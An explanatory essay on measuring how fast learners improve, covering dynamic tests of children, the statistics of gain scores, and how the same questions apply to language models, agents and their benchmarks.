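# Measuring how fast AI systems learn, rather than what they already know

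## What does it mean to measure learning rather than knowledge?

Most tests of people and AI systems measure what the test-taker can do at the time. A smaller group of tests includes some teaching and measures how much the test-taker improves. Psychologists developed such tests for people during the twentieth century. AI researchers have recently begun to build them for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants.

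Measuring how much a learner gained from a lesson takes a test score from before the lesson and one from after it. For example, three learners might take the same lesson, with tests of equal difficulty before and after. The first goes from 40 out of 100 to 45, the second goes from 40 to 80, and the third, who already knew the subject, scores 80 both times. The first two learners have the same score before the lesson, and the last two have the same score after it, so neither test alone is enough to tell all three apart.

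### Static tests and dynamic tests

A static test scores what the test-taker can do now, without giving help or feedback. School exams are static. So are most reasoning tests, which present items in a fixed order and without feedback, according to *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, a study of schoolchildren's reasoning. The result is a "snapshot", as *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* puts it, of what someone has already acquired.

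A dynamic test includes teaching, hints or feedback, and scores how the test-taker responds to them. In *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability* (1992), the psychologist Susan Embretson gave one to 582 US Air Force recruits. The recruits saw a flat, marked pattern on a screen and picked the cube it would fold into. They then spent about ten minutes on practice items, using hinged wooden models of the patterns, and took a second version of the test. After a short lesson in strategy, they took a third version. The whole session lasted no more than an hour. Other dynamic tests replace the lesson with a series of hints and count how many the learner needs.

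The simplest way to score such a test is with a gain score, which is the score after teaching minus the score before it. The two learners above have gain scores of 5 and 40. Gain scores are hard to interpret because going from 40 to 45 may be a different achievement from going from 90 to 95. Psychometricians have distrusted them for more than half a century, partly for this reason.

A gain score also leaves out how performance changed along the way, which a learning curve shows by plotting performance against the amount of experience. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group Seed, tracked AI systems' scores as they worked on long technical tasks. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. An early attempt scored 42.8 out of 100 and the last scored 67.0, a gain of 24.2 points. GPT-5.5 gained 7.4 of those points between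 the fourth and fifth hours, when it found a better physical model of the source, then took the remaining seven hours to gain another 7.3.

Learning speed is how much performance improves per unit of experience, so a figure for it can't be interpreted unless the unit is stated. The unit can be examples, hours, training steps, or tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). A system that learns a lot per example may learn little per hour if it takes a long time over each one. The measured speed also depends on which part of the learning curve is used. In the gravitational-wave run, the speed in points per hour was about seven times higher in the fifth hour than afterwards.

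### An old complaint

The objection to static tests dates back to at least 1921, when the psychologist Walter Dearborn complained that they measure what examinees already know, which is not necessarily what they can learn. Embretson opens her study with his complaint, which he made at what she describes as the first conference on measuring intelligence.

S. S. Colvin of Brown University gave a good defence of static tests in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*. He agreed that intelligence is the capacity to learn, and granted that the tests of the day mostly asked for vocabulary, general information and arithmetic. But he thought they could still work, because they "test ability to learn by discovering what has already been learned". If children have had the same schooling, the ones who know more must have learned faster, so a static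 score indirectly measures how fast they learn and is easy to collect.

Colvin made clear that this argument holds only if everyone who takes the test has had a common opportunity to learn what is in it. That is roughly true for children in one school, but hardly ever for language models. Developers train them on collections of text that differ in content and size, and some of those collections include the test questions or something close to them, a problem known as contamination. Two models may therefore get the same score in quite different ways, and the score alone does not show how each model got it.

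### Three ways a language model can improve

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. After the main training, the model can still get better at a task in three ways, which differ in where what it learns is stored and how long it lasts.

**Material in the context.** The context is everything in the model's input: the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or worked examples. A model given the manual for an unfamiliar machine will usually answer questions about that machine better than before. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so the improvement lasts only as long as the material remains in the input. Input length is also limited, and the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that performance can fall sharply as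 the input grows, even within the length the model supports.

**Feedback over a long run, with notes and files.** Here the model works as an agent inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can act, see the result and try again. In ByteDance's *EdgeBench*, an agent spends at least 12 hours editing files in a workspace, running its own tests and submitting its work to a separate judge program, which returns scores or diagnostics. The paper describes the mechanism as in-context learning, since the agent improves by taking each result into its context. Files remain after a session's context is gone. One harness tested in the paper repeatedly starts a fresh session on the same workspace, and each new session begins by reading progress.md, where earlier sessions left notes and the harness added the judge's comments.

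Such notes can improve an agent's performance considerably. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents built on unchanged models saved the verdicts and corrections they received to an external memory. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed store. In the experiments, the agents solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

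**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. The lesson is then present in every later session, without the need for notes. Fine-tuning takes more resources than the other routes. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps its skills in an external library, gives the need for large amounts of data and computing power as the reason most agents run on frozen weights. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had, and removing one bad lesson from the weights is much harder than deleting a line from a file.

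| Route | Where the lesson sits | Do the weights change? | What remains when the session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material in the context | The model's input | No | Nothing |
| Feedback over a long run, with notes and files | The input, plus files outside the model | No | The notes and files, if the harness keeps them |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Yes | The changed model |

Researchers disagree about whether the middle row counts as learning. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that it does not, because each session starts from the same frozen weights however many notes the agent has accumulated. They compare the agent to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and benefits only if they open it and recognise that the entry applies, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can apply it anywhere without looking it up. The survey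 *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that memory counts as learning if it improves what the agent does later, whether or not the weights change. This is still a fairly demanding standard, because a useful note has to survive in storage, and the agent has to retrieve it, take it into account and do better as a result.

Much of this dispute is about whether the learner is the model alone or the model with its notes. Xu and colleagues accept that the whole system, notes included, may improve substantially, but their point is about the model without its notes. Which one to measure depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how useful an agent will be after a month in its offices should test the agent with its notes. A researcher comparing two models should give both the same harness, because otherwise the result may reflect which one had the better system for storing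 and finding notes.

### Why AI benchmarks are static

Researchers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Nearly all are static by design. *EvaLearn* (2025), an early test of learning in language models, describes the standard method as parallel evaluation, in which the model attempts independent items separately and its score is the average across them.

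Independent test items are useful because their order makes no difference, a laboratory can run thousands of them at once, and the uncertainty of the average score is easy to calculate. A model that gets half of 400 independent questions right has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2.5 percentage points, and four times as many questions would halve it. If the model learned from each question, its score would depend on their order, and this simple calculation would no longer be valid.

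A standard benchmark cannot show a language model learning, because the model starts every question with a clean context and the same weights. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call such a system stateless and note that, by construction, it cannot improve from one item to the next. By contrast, a pupil taking an exam still remembers question 3 on reaching question 4, so even a static test lets people learn a little.

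Question sets such as MMLU and GPQA, which resemble exams in many academic subjects, fit this description completely. Agent benchmarks fit it less obviously. On SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software, an agent can run code and correct itself along the way. But the score depends only on whether the final fix works, and *The Agent's First Day* (2026) criticises agent benchmarks in general for treating tasks as isolated, one-shot challenges, with no chance to apply the lessons of one task to the next.

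Letting a model answer existing benchmark questions in sequence and remember them would not measure learning, because benchmark builders choose diverse questions, so answering one helps very little with the next. Asawa and colleagues therefore wrote new tasks whose questions share a hidden structure. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar shop database with cryptic column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works out these conventions early needs fewer queries later.

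The same researchers also use "gain" to mean a system's result on an item with its accumulated experience minus its result on the same item without any. Unlike a gain score, which compares results before and after learning, this difference can't rise simply because the later items were easier. Researchers can make this comparison as often as necessary by restarting a model with an empty context or loading its original weights. They can't do the same with a human learner, who can't unlearn a lesson on request.

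### Two questions about learning scores

Measuring learning is worth the effort only if learning scores reveal something that static scores do not. This added value is called incremental validity, meaning how much a score improves a prediction that already uses other scores. It is hard for learning scores to add much, because scores on ordinary reasoning tests already track school grades closely, as Colvin's argument gives us reason to expect. In 1992, Embretson found that the few recent studies of dynamic tests, which had small samples, gave only weak support for any added value, although her own results were more encouraging. More than thirty years later, *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* still treats the question as open for schoolchildren. The answer could be different for AI systems, because their opportunities to learn differ much more than children's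 do.

The other question is about safety. Some AI developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability (in designing weapons, say, or breaking into computer systems) at which they have said stronger safeguards are required. Suppose the threshold on some test is 75 and two models both score 40 before release, but a week of feedback or a modest amount of fine-tuning would bring one to 45 and the other to 80. A static test would miss this difference, while a measure of learning speed might reveal it in time for the developer to act.

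A score may also jump from 40 to 80 because the lesson prompted the model to use an ability it already had, rather than teaching it a new one. Researchers call this elicitation. In that case, the model was already over the threshold at the first test, and the score of 40 understated its ability.

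## How do dynamic tests of human learners work?

Most dynamic tests for people start from an idea of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. A child usually reaches a higher level when working with an adult or a more knowledgeable classmate than when working alone. Vygotsky called the distance between these two levels the zone of proximal development. A static test measures only the level the child reaches alone. Psychologists in this tradition are interested in the higher level because they assume that what a child can do with help today shows up in the next steps of the child's development, as Dörfler, Golke and Artelt explain in *Dynamic Assessment and its Potential for the Assessment of Reading Competence*.

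This definition doesn't specify what kind of help the child gets, which affects how far the child gets. A demonstration, for example, will usually take a child further than a word of encouragement. The zone may also differ from subject to subject. Test designers therefore have to decide what help to give, when to give it and what to record. *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment* (Poehner, 2008) sorts the main procedures by whether the examiner follows a script.

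### With and without a script

In the Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein's Learning Potential Assessment Device, an examiner works through a fixed set of reasoning and memory tasks with one child. The examiner chooses the wording, order and amount of help. If the child rushes, the examiner slows the child down. If the child answers without comparing the figures, the examiner asks for a comparison, or teaches a concept that the child seems to lack. Feuerstein called this kind of help "mediation". The examiner then describes where the child's thinking went wrong and what corrected it.

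Such descriptions may be very useful to a teacher, but they are hard to compare because two examiners may give the same child different help. The American psychologist Milton Budoff objected that "it is difficult to distinguish the contribution the tester makes" from what the student understands. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, add that teachers found Feuerstein's language hard to follow and that few people now use the device, although his ideas have influenced many psychologists.

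Budoff's own method, test-train-test, standardizes both the testing and the training. Budoff, Corman and Gimon used it with 54 pupils at a bilingual school in New England (*An Educational Test of Learning Potential Assessment with Spanish-Speaking Youth*, 1976). The pupils took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which each item is a pattern with a piece missing and six pieces to choose from. They all had the same 45-minute lesson, then took the test again. In the lesson, a trainer projected practice problems onto a blackboard, beginning with an American flag that had a piece missing. The pupils had to draw the missing piece before looking at the choices. Budoff's group added the drawing because many children could work out one feature of the piece but forgot it while working out the second. The average score rose from 21.2 to 25.1 out of 36.

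Budoff and his colleagues measured reasoning ability by the score after training rather than by the gain. They thought that the children, most from poor families, had done badly at first partly because such puzzles were unfamiliar, and that the training made up for this. In an earlier study of 188 Spanish-speaking children, the average score rose from the 25th percentile for their age before training to the 67th after it. The second figure is hard to interpret because the norms come from children who had not been trained.

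Budoff also sorted learners into high scorers (who did well from the start), gainers (who improved after the lesson), and nongainers (who did badly both times). The labels are comparable across children because every child got the same lesson. But a nongainer might have learned from a different lesson, and the score doesn't show why this one failed.

### Hints inside the test

Test-train-test is slow because the two tests are normally held on different days. The alternative is to help the learner during the test, as soon as they give a wrong answer. Dörfler and colleagues point out that this help has to be brief.

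Jürgen Guthke of Leipzig University used this approach in his Lerntest ("learning test"). One version uses an invented language to measure language aptitude. The examinee sees rows of shapes next to made-up words and has to work out the phrase for a new row. In Poehner's example, the answer is "gadu ski la", where "gadu" means triangle, "ski" means square and "la" gives their positions. After the first wrong answer, the examiner only asks the examinee to think again. After the second, the examiner says that some rows are more relevant than others. The examiner identifies those rows after the third wrong answer and says what to compare in them after the fourth. After the fifth, the examiner gives the solution and explains it.

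The examiner records how many hints the examinee needed, how long the test took, and a profile of the errors and the help that worked. A teacher can use the profile to plan lessons, after which the examinee takes a parallel version of the test and should need fewer hints. Because the five hints are the same throughout, they may not address the examinee's difficulty. Someone who has found the right rows but keeps forgetting a word isn't helped by being told which rows to look at, yet those hints still count in the score.

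Guthke moved beyond general intelligence tests because he thought that people have a separate zone of proximal development for each domain. The American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown also worked within particular domains. In *The zone of proximal development* (1984), they and their colleagues argued that a student's zone in a domain helps predict later performance in that domain.

Their method is graduated prompts, a fixed series of hints from vague to explicit, scored by how many the learner needs. According to a Temple University summary, the learner first takes a test without help, then works on problems with increasingly specific hints until they succeed, and finally takes another test without help. The final test includes both the kind of problem they practised and problems that require the same knowledge in a new setting. Examiners give hints but no direct teaching, so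 they cannot address a misunderstanding that the hints were not designed for.

Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl were more interested in how learners reach their answers. In their testing-the-limits procedure, the examiner interrupts the test and asks the child to think aloud, or to explain why the chosen answer is right and the others are wrong. The examiner uses set wordings and makes these requests after both right and wrong answers. Carlson and Wiedl also varied the procedure, for example by giving hints during the test and asking for explanations only afterwards. Like the Lerntest, the procedure produces a score and a profile, but the profile is harder to interpret because it also has to cover everything the child said.

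Asking children to talk through a problem is itself a form of help. According to Poehner, studies consistently find that children who do badly on static tests improve more when asked to do this than children who were already doing well. This means that the examiner can't hear a child's reasoning without changing it.

### One item, two children

Vogelaar, Sweijen and Resing (2019), in *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, used graduated prompts to test Dutch seven- and eight-year-olds on figure analogies ("A is to B as C is to what?"). The children drew their answers. Each item had up to six prompts: two general ones about how to approach the problem, three about the item itself, and a final one in which the examiner led the child through the solution. A simpler item with four hints shows how the scoring works.

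Picture A is a small white triangle with a dot above it. Picture B is a large black triangle with a dot to its right. Picture C is a small white square with a dot to its right. From A to B, the shape grows and turns black, and the dot moves a quarter turn clockwise. The same changes turn C into a large black square with a dot below it.

Suppose two children, Ana and Ben, both draw a large black square with the dot on the right. They copied the dot's position from B instead of its movement. Both would score zero on a static test. In a dynamic test, the examiner starts giving them hints.

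| Hint | What the examiner does | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the child to look again and remember how they solved the last item | Moves the dot to the bottom: correct | Draws the same answer |
| 2 | Asks what changes between the first picture and the second | | Mentions size and colour, and leaves the dot on the right |
| 3 | Points out that the dot moves a quarter turn clockwise, and asks where the same move would take it in the third picture | | Moves the dot to the bottom: correct |
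| 4 | Draws the answer and explains each step | | |
| **Hints needed** | | **1** | **3** |

Ana needed one hint and Ben needed three, so Ana has the better score. Over six such items, the total could range from 0 to 24.

The count gives every hint equal weight, although the first contains no information about the item and the third nearly gives the answer away. Ana may have understood the rule all along and made a slip, in which case her one hint measures carelessness more than learning. Ben may have followed the third hint without understanding the general idea. If he solves the next moving-dot item with one hint or none, he has probably learned something.

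Vogelaar and his colleagues expected this kind of improvement from the first six-item training session to the second. The 36 trained children did need fewer prompts in the second session, but with a group that size, the drop could have been due to chance. The training as a whole seemed to work better, since trained children improved more from the first test to the last than children who had spent the sessions on mazes and dot-to-dot puzzles. Part of that advantage may have come from practice, because the untrained children had seen fewer analogies.

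### Fitting the help or comparing the scores

Ana's and Ben's scores are comparable because both children heard the same hints in the same order. But the examiner had to keep working down the list even after noticing what was wrong. An examiner using Feuerstein's method would have asked Ben about the dot straight away. Ben might have solved the problem sooner, but the examiner could not have ranked him fairly against Ana.

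Poehner favours free interaction because he thinks an examiner who follows a script is less likely to find out what the learner is capable of. He notes that, for people who see the aim as the learner's development, it may be unethical to withhold help that would work. But a school system can hardly compare thousands of pupils without a script, and Poehner accepts that scripted procedures are strongest for this purpose.

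Software can ease the conflict by choosing a prepared hint to suit each mistake. The Figural Analogies Learning Test (FALT), a recent descendant of Guthke's tests, does this. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* reports a trial of it with 279 Swiss schoolchildren. Each of the test's 16 puzzles shows three figures in a four-cell grid, and the child picks the missing figure from eight options. The figures consist of a main shape, a trapezium and a dot, and the child has to find between one and three rules for how these parts turn or move.

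After a wrong answer, the child goes to practice puzzles of similar complexity. If they make a mistake there, a message tells them to try again. After a second mistake, they see a short video about the part they misplaced, so a child like Ben would see one about the dot. After a third, they see a video that goes through all the rules in the puzzle, and after a fourth, they see the solution and are asked to think about why it is right. The answers change places between attempts, which makes it harder to succeed by elimination. The score is the number of steps the child takes, as a percentage of the most they could have taken by that point in the test, so a lower score is better.

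The researchers randomly assigned the children to three groups. One group of 90 did the 16 puzzles as a static test. Another 107 took the FALT on a tablet, with a synthetic voice explaining the videos through headphones. The remaining 82 used the same software with the sound off, while a trained instructor sat beside them and gave equivalent explanations. Two weeks later, all the children took the static test.

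The static group then averaged 6.4 out of 16, the tablet group 7.8 and the instructor group 9.7. The instructor group led the static group by 0.84 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the children's scores spread around the average), which is large by the usual conventions. The tablet group's lead was 0.36, which is fairly small. About two-thirds of the children who took the FALT never reached the three-rule puzzles in the first session. The researchers take their later advantage as a sign that the children had learned a method rather than memorised particular answers.

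The instructors also affected scores on the FALT itself. Children with an instructor used 35% of the possible steps on average, compared with 48% for children with only the tablet, although the hints were meant to be equivalent. So scripting the instructor's words does not fully standardize the help. The researchers think the constant interaction kept children attentive and stopped them giving up. They can't be sure the human voice made the difference, because the instructor group had one-to-one sessions while the others worked in groups of up to five. Either way, children's scores from the two versions can't be compared with each other. Neither version's scores correlated more closely with school grades than the static test's scores did.

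### Teaching an invented alphabet

Hints do not remove differences in what children knew before the test. Colvin's defence of static tests had a similar weakness, because it assumed that everyone had had the same chance to learn the material. One solution is to teach something that none of the children can have met before.

Reading researchers have good reason to try dynamic tests, because many children who are just starting school score close to zero on ordinary reading tests, so those tests can't tell them apart. *Predicting reading outcomes in school starters* (Nash, Dixon and Clarke, 2026) also explains that a low score may be a sign of dyslexia, or may mean that the child has had little chance to learn.

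The project report by Nash, Clarke and colleagues, *Can dynamic assessment predict reading development*, describes their alternative, which they gave to 317 children in Leeds with an average age of five years and three months. It is a computer game about a crocodile looking for treasure, and the children have to learn a secret code to help him. The game takes about 20 minutes and has four stages:

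1. The child sees each symbol, hears its sound and repeats it, with feedback, for up to 30 attempts.
2. An animation brings two symbols together while their sounds blend into one. At first the child only watches, then repeats the sounds and the blend, then produces the blend alone. In the last round the child has to remember the sounds as well.
3. The child blends up to 20 pairs, for one point each. The computer gives feedback, and the researcher supplies any sound that the child has forgotten. A child who gets two blocks of four right in a row can stop early.
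4. Children who did well enough in the third stage read 12 nonsense words written in the symbols. The words get longer, and there is no help.

The children don't need to be tested on the symbols before the game, because none of them knows any yet. Each child's final score therefore shows how much they learned, at least about the symbols.

The Leeds group adapted the game from a Danish test. In *Predicting reading disabilities using dynamic assessment of decoding*, 158 Danish kindergarten children learned three new letters and combined their sounds into new words. *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) lists several other versions. Dutch children learned to read Dutch words in Hebrew letters, American children learned sounds for Mandarin characters, and German children read syllables written as dots and dashes. Another American test uses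 nonwords in the ordinary alphabet. The child learns to read words like "vop", then "vope", then "vopping", and has to get five out of six unfamiliar examples right before moving on. A child who fails gets the lesson again in a more explicit form.

Some children still have an advantage when the symbols are new. In Leeds, scores on the nonsense words had a correlation of 0.55 with proficiency in English (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Two ordinary static tests had only slightly higher correlations, 0.60 for awareness of speech sounds and 0.62 for knowledge of letters. Scores from the blending practice were less closely related to English proficiency, at 0.27. One likely reason for the advantage is that learning to read any alphabet involves blending sounds, so children who had practised it at school could use it on the crocodile's code. The researchers had meant to test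 the children earlier in the school year, but did so in May and June.

### Measuring learners or helping them

The Leeds researchers call their game a dynamic assessment, and many writers use that term for everything described so far. Elliott and colleagues think the term covers two different activities. In dynamic testing, the psychologist gives help to improve the measurement and is interested in the test result. In dynamic assessment, the examiner is mainly concerned with the teaching that follows and looks for information that will help a particular child.

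To show how far apart the two can be, they recall Elliott's visit to a leading researcher abroad, who demonstrated a sophisticated range of dynamic tests. When asked how the tests could be used to help children, the researcher replied that this was a matter for educationalists.

On this division, Budoff's method is dynamic testing and Feuerstein's is dynamic assessment. Guthke's falls in between because it produces both a score and a profile for the teacher. The crocodile game is mostly testing, since it is meant to identify children at risk. To work, a test has to give scores that can be trusted and compared, while an assessment has to lead to better teaching. Elliott and colleagues found little evidence that assessments do so. Support still came mainly from case studies, and where training improved children's underlying mental skills in the laboratory, the benefits tended not to carry over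 to the classroom.

Elliott and colleagues also warn that psychologists have several names for what these procedures measure, such as "learning potential", "cognitive modifiability" and "trainability", and that many writers treat them as interchangeable. They admit that Elliott's own earlier review did too little to question this. If the terms mean different things, a test might measure one well and another poorly, so each needs its own evidence. Feuerstein, for instance, used "modifiability" to mean a person's capacity for lasting change in how they think. Embretson used the same word in her study of Air Force recruits, where she measured the effect of a short lesson on folding cubes.

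Vogelaar and his colleagues compared children in the top tenth on Raven's matrices, whom they called gifted, with children of average ability. The two groups' scores improved by similar amounts, but the gifted children needed fewer of the item-specific hints. The gifted children therefore had more learning potential if the term means needing little help, but not clearly more if it means improvement. The trained group included only 14 gifted children, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in improvement.

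## Can improvement be measured reliably?

Differences in improvement are hard to detect partly because of small samples like Vogelaar's. They are also harder to measure than differences in ability, because a gain score is calculated from two tests and contains the errors of both.

### What subtraction does to error

If a child could take equivalent versions of a test over and over without tiring or learning, the scores would still vary because of lucky guesses, lapses of attention and the choice of questions. Psychologists call the average of these scores the child's true score. The error in any one score is its difference from that average. Reliability is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in a group's scores that comes from differences between true scores. It ranges from 0, when all the variance comes from error, to 1, when there is no error.

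Gain scores can be unreliable even when each test is fairly reliable. Suppose pretest scores have a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100) and a reliability of 0.80. True differences between people then account for 80 of the variance and error for 20. After a lesson, the same people take an equivalent test with the same spread and reliability, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.70. The variance of the gains is 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.70 × 10 × 10 = 60. If the two tests' errors are independent, they contribute 20 each, or 40 in total. The remaining 20 comes from real differences in improvement, so the gain scores have a reliability of 20/60, or about 0.33.

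The general formula, which appears in the 1996 paper by Williams and Zimmerman, *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, also covers tests with different spreads:

reliability of the gain = (λR₁ + R₂/λ − 2r) / (λ + 1/λ − 2r)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the pretest and posttest, r is the correlation between them, and λ is the pretest's standard deviation divided by the posttest's. In the example, λ is 1 and the formula gives (0.80 + 0.80 − 1.40) / (1 + 1 − 1.40), or 0.33. If the lesson widens the spread of scores so that the posttest's standard deviation is 20, λ falls to 0.5 and the formula gives (0.40 + 1.60 − 1.40) / (0.50 + 2.00 − 1.40), or about 0.55.

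With both reliabilities still at 0.80, other correlations give these results:

| Correlation between the tests | Reliability of the gain, equal spreads | Reliability of the gain, posttest spread doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Two tests taken on the same day may share some of their errors. For example, a child with a headache does worse on both, so the headache has little effect on the gain. Williams and Zimmerman point out that the formula then makes gain scores look less reliable than they are.

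### Bereiter's three paradoxes

The educational psychologist Carl Bereiter set out three paradoxes in *Some Persisting Dilemmas in the Measurement of Change* (1963). He remarked that he had heard colleagues abandon a major research aim for purely statistical reasons only when they were studying change.

One problem is that gain scores are most reliable when the two tests correlate weakly, as the table shows. Two tests of the same ability should correlate closely, and when they don't, researchers usually suspect that the tests are unreliable. Researchers therefore seem unable to have both reliable gain scores and two tests that clearly measure the same thing.

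A one-point gain may not represent the same amount of learning everywhere on the scale. Going from 10% correct to 20% doubles the number of right answers, while going from 85% to 95% removes two-thirds of the mistakes. Both are gains of ten points, and the scores don't show which took more learning.

Converting percentages to log-odds is one way to compare gains from different starting scores. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If all the questions are equally hard, going from 10% to 20% raises the log-odds by 0.81, going from 45% to 55% raises them by 0.40, and going from 85% to 95% raises them by 1.21. On this scale, the ten-point gain near the top is about three times as large as the one in the middle.

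Gain scores can also understate learning near the top and bottom of the scale. A child who scores 95% on the pretest can gain at most five points, however much the lesson taught (a ceiling effect). A beginner may learn a good deal and still be unable to answer the easiest question, so the gain score is zero (a floor effect).

Bereiter's remaining paradox is that gains tend to correlate negatively with starting scores, partly for reasons unrelated to learning. Suppose the pretest average is 50, with the same standard deviation of 10 and reliability of 0.80. Children who score 30 are, on average, both weak and unlucky, and their true scores average 34. If they take an equivalent test with no lesson in between, their bad luck won't usually repeat, and they will "gain" about four points. Through the same effect, called regression to the mean, children who score 70 will lose about four.

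Regression to the mean can happen even without measurement error, which Frederic Lord's *Elementary Models for Measuring Change* treats as a separate source of confusion. The paper uses the example of a population whose weights are stable overall, although each person's weight fluctuates. The heaviest people this year will on average be somewhat less extreme next year, even if the scales are perfect.

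Measurement error strengthens the negative correlation between starting scores and gains. In the example with equal spreads, the correlation is −0.25 for true scores but −0.39 for observed scores. A researcher who took the observed figure at face value would overestimate how much more the lesson helps weak learners. Regression to the mean also affects Budoff's sorting of children into high scorers, gainers and nongainers, because some gainers will be children who had a bad day on the first test.

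### The advice to give up on gains

Cronbach and Furby (1970) argued in *How We Should Measure "Change"* that gain scores are rarely useful, however carefully researchers adjust them. They thought people who ask about gains would usually be "better advised to frame their questions in other ways", and suggested how to do so for each purpose.

To find out whether a lesson works, researchers can randomly assign people to take it or not, then compare their final scores, adjusting for their pretest scores. They don't need to calculate anyone's gain. To find out what sort of person learns most, they can look for traits that go with high final scores among people with the same pretest score.

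Cronbach and Furby accepted a kind of gain score for only one purpose, which was picking out fast learners. Raw gains are unsuitable because they favour people with low pretest scores. It is better to predict each person's final score from everything known about them at the start, and look for people who score higher than predicted. Cronbach and Furby warned that even then it is very hard to rule out luck.

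They were also sceptical about using gains to define "learning ability". A gain score subtracts exactly one point for each point on the pretest, and they saw no reason why that should be the right amount. They preferred to keep the pretest and posttest scores separate and use the data to find which combination, if any, correlates with the other things that a measure of learning ability should predict.

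Another of their objections would apply even to tests without error. People practising a physical skill first have to understand the task, and Cronbach and Furby suggested that bright people do this within the first few trials. After that, the brighter people may gain less than others, who are still improving because they are still working out the task. A gain therefore depends on when measurement starts and stops, and two people with equal gains may have been learning different things.

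### The defence

David Rogosa and John Willett replied in 1983 with an algebraic argument and a worked example. The Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* describes their paper as a challenge to the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Williams and Zimmerman traced the problem to the textbook tables' assumption that the pretest and posttest have equal spreads. If the two tests are equally reliable and positively correlated, this assumption makes gain scores look least reliable.

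The assumption that scores are equally spread on both tests is often false when there is a lesson between them. Beginners mostly get low scores, and teaching spreads the scores out because some people learn much more than others. Researchers can also make the spreads equal by accident. Converting each test to standard scores gives both a standard deviation of 1, which erases the extra spread and some of the evidence that people improved by different amounts.

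Gain scores can be reliable in practice. In one of the trials in *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, a questionnaire on rumination (dwelling on negative thoughts) had a reliability of 0.94 before treatment and 0.95 after, and scores from the two times had a correlation of 0.55. Change scores adjusted for people's starting scores had a reliability of 0.90, and unadjusted change scores were about as reliable. This was possible because the questionnaire was very reliable and people differed greatly in how much they changed.

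Williams and Zimmerman accepted that many gain scores are unreliable, and argued only that this isn't mathematically inevitable. In reply to a similar defence, Edwards (1994) said that the conditions that make gain scores unreliable, modestly reliable tests with a positive correlation, are common in real research. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, adds that careful researchers tend to create the worst conditions for gain scores, because they give the same stable test twice within a short time to people who change only modestly.

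So the critics are right that gains are unreliable when a short lesson covers something people can already do and helps everyone by about the same amount. Gains can be reliable, as the defenders say, when a longer course teaches something new and some people learn far more than others. Many dynamic tests of reasoning seem closer to the short lesson, since their training lasts an hour or two at most. *Puzzling with potential* (Stevenson, 2012), a thesis on dynamic tests for children, reports that researchers most often measure potential by the posttest score because they worry that gains are unreliable.

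Unequal spreads don't entirely make gain scores trustworthy either. In the example where the posttest's spread doubles, the gain has a correlation of 0.88 with the posttest, so it is more reliable partly because it is nearly the same measure as the posttest. This does no harm if everyone starts from nothing, as in the crocodile game, because the final score is then the amount learned. A ceiling on the posttest can shrink its spread instead. If the spread halves, with the same reliabilities and correlation, the gain again has a reliability of 0.55, but it has a correlation of −0.88 with the pretest, so it mostly measures who started low.

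Reliability also matters less for groups than for individuals. If a lesson raised everyone's true score by exactly ten points, the gains would have a reliability of zero because there would be no real differences between them, but the lesson would still have worked. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) explains that reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while the power to detect an effect depends on their absolute sizes. In the first example, where the gains had a reliability of 0.33, the average gain of 100 people would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. An average improvement of five points would be unmistakable, even though the scores would be a poor guide to who had improved most.

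Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, analysed tests that 1,517 students took before and after a statewide programme. The gains in their scores were most reliable for comparing individual students and least reliable for comparing school districts.

Researchers could settle many of these arguments case by case by calculating the reliability of their own gain scores. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, as Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues note, require this whenever someone interprets a difference between scores and acts on it. But Mohiyeddini says that most published evaluations report neither the tests' reliabilities nor the correlation between the tests, so readers can't do the calculation themselves. Testing people more than twice also helps. Willett showed in 1989 that one or two extra rounds can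 make measures of individual change much more reliable, depending on how far apart the rounds are.

### Embretson's model

Embretson tried to deal with Bereiter's paradoxes by replacing the subtraction with a model of how people answer each question. It extends the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and the item's difficulty. Embretson (1991), in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*, added a new term for each later test:

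P = exp(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ − b) / [1 + exp(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ − b)]

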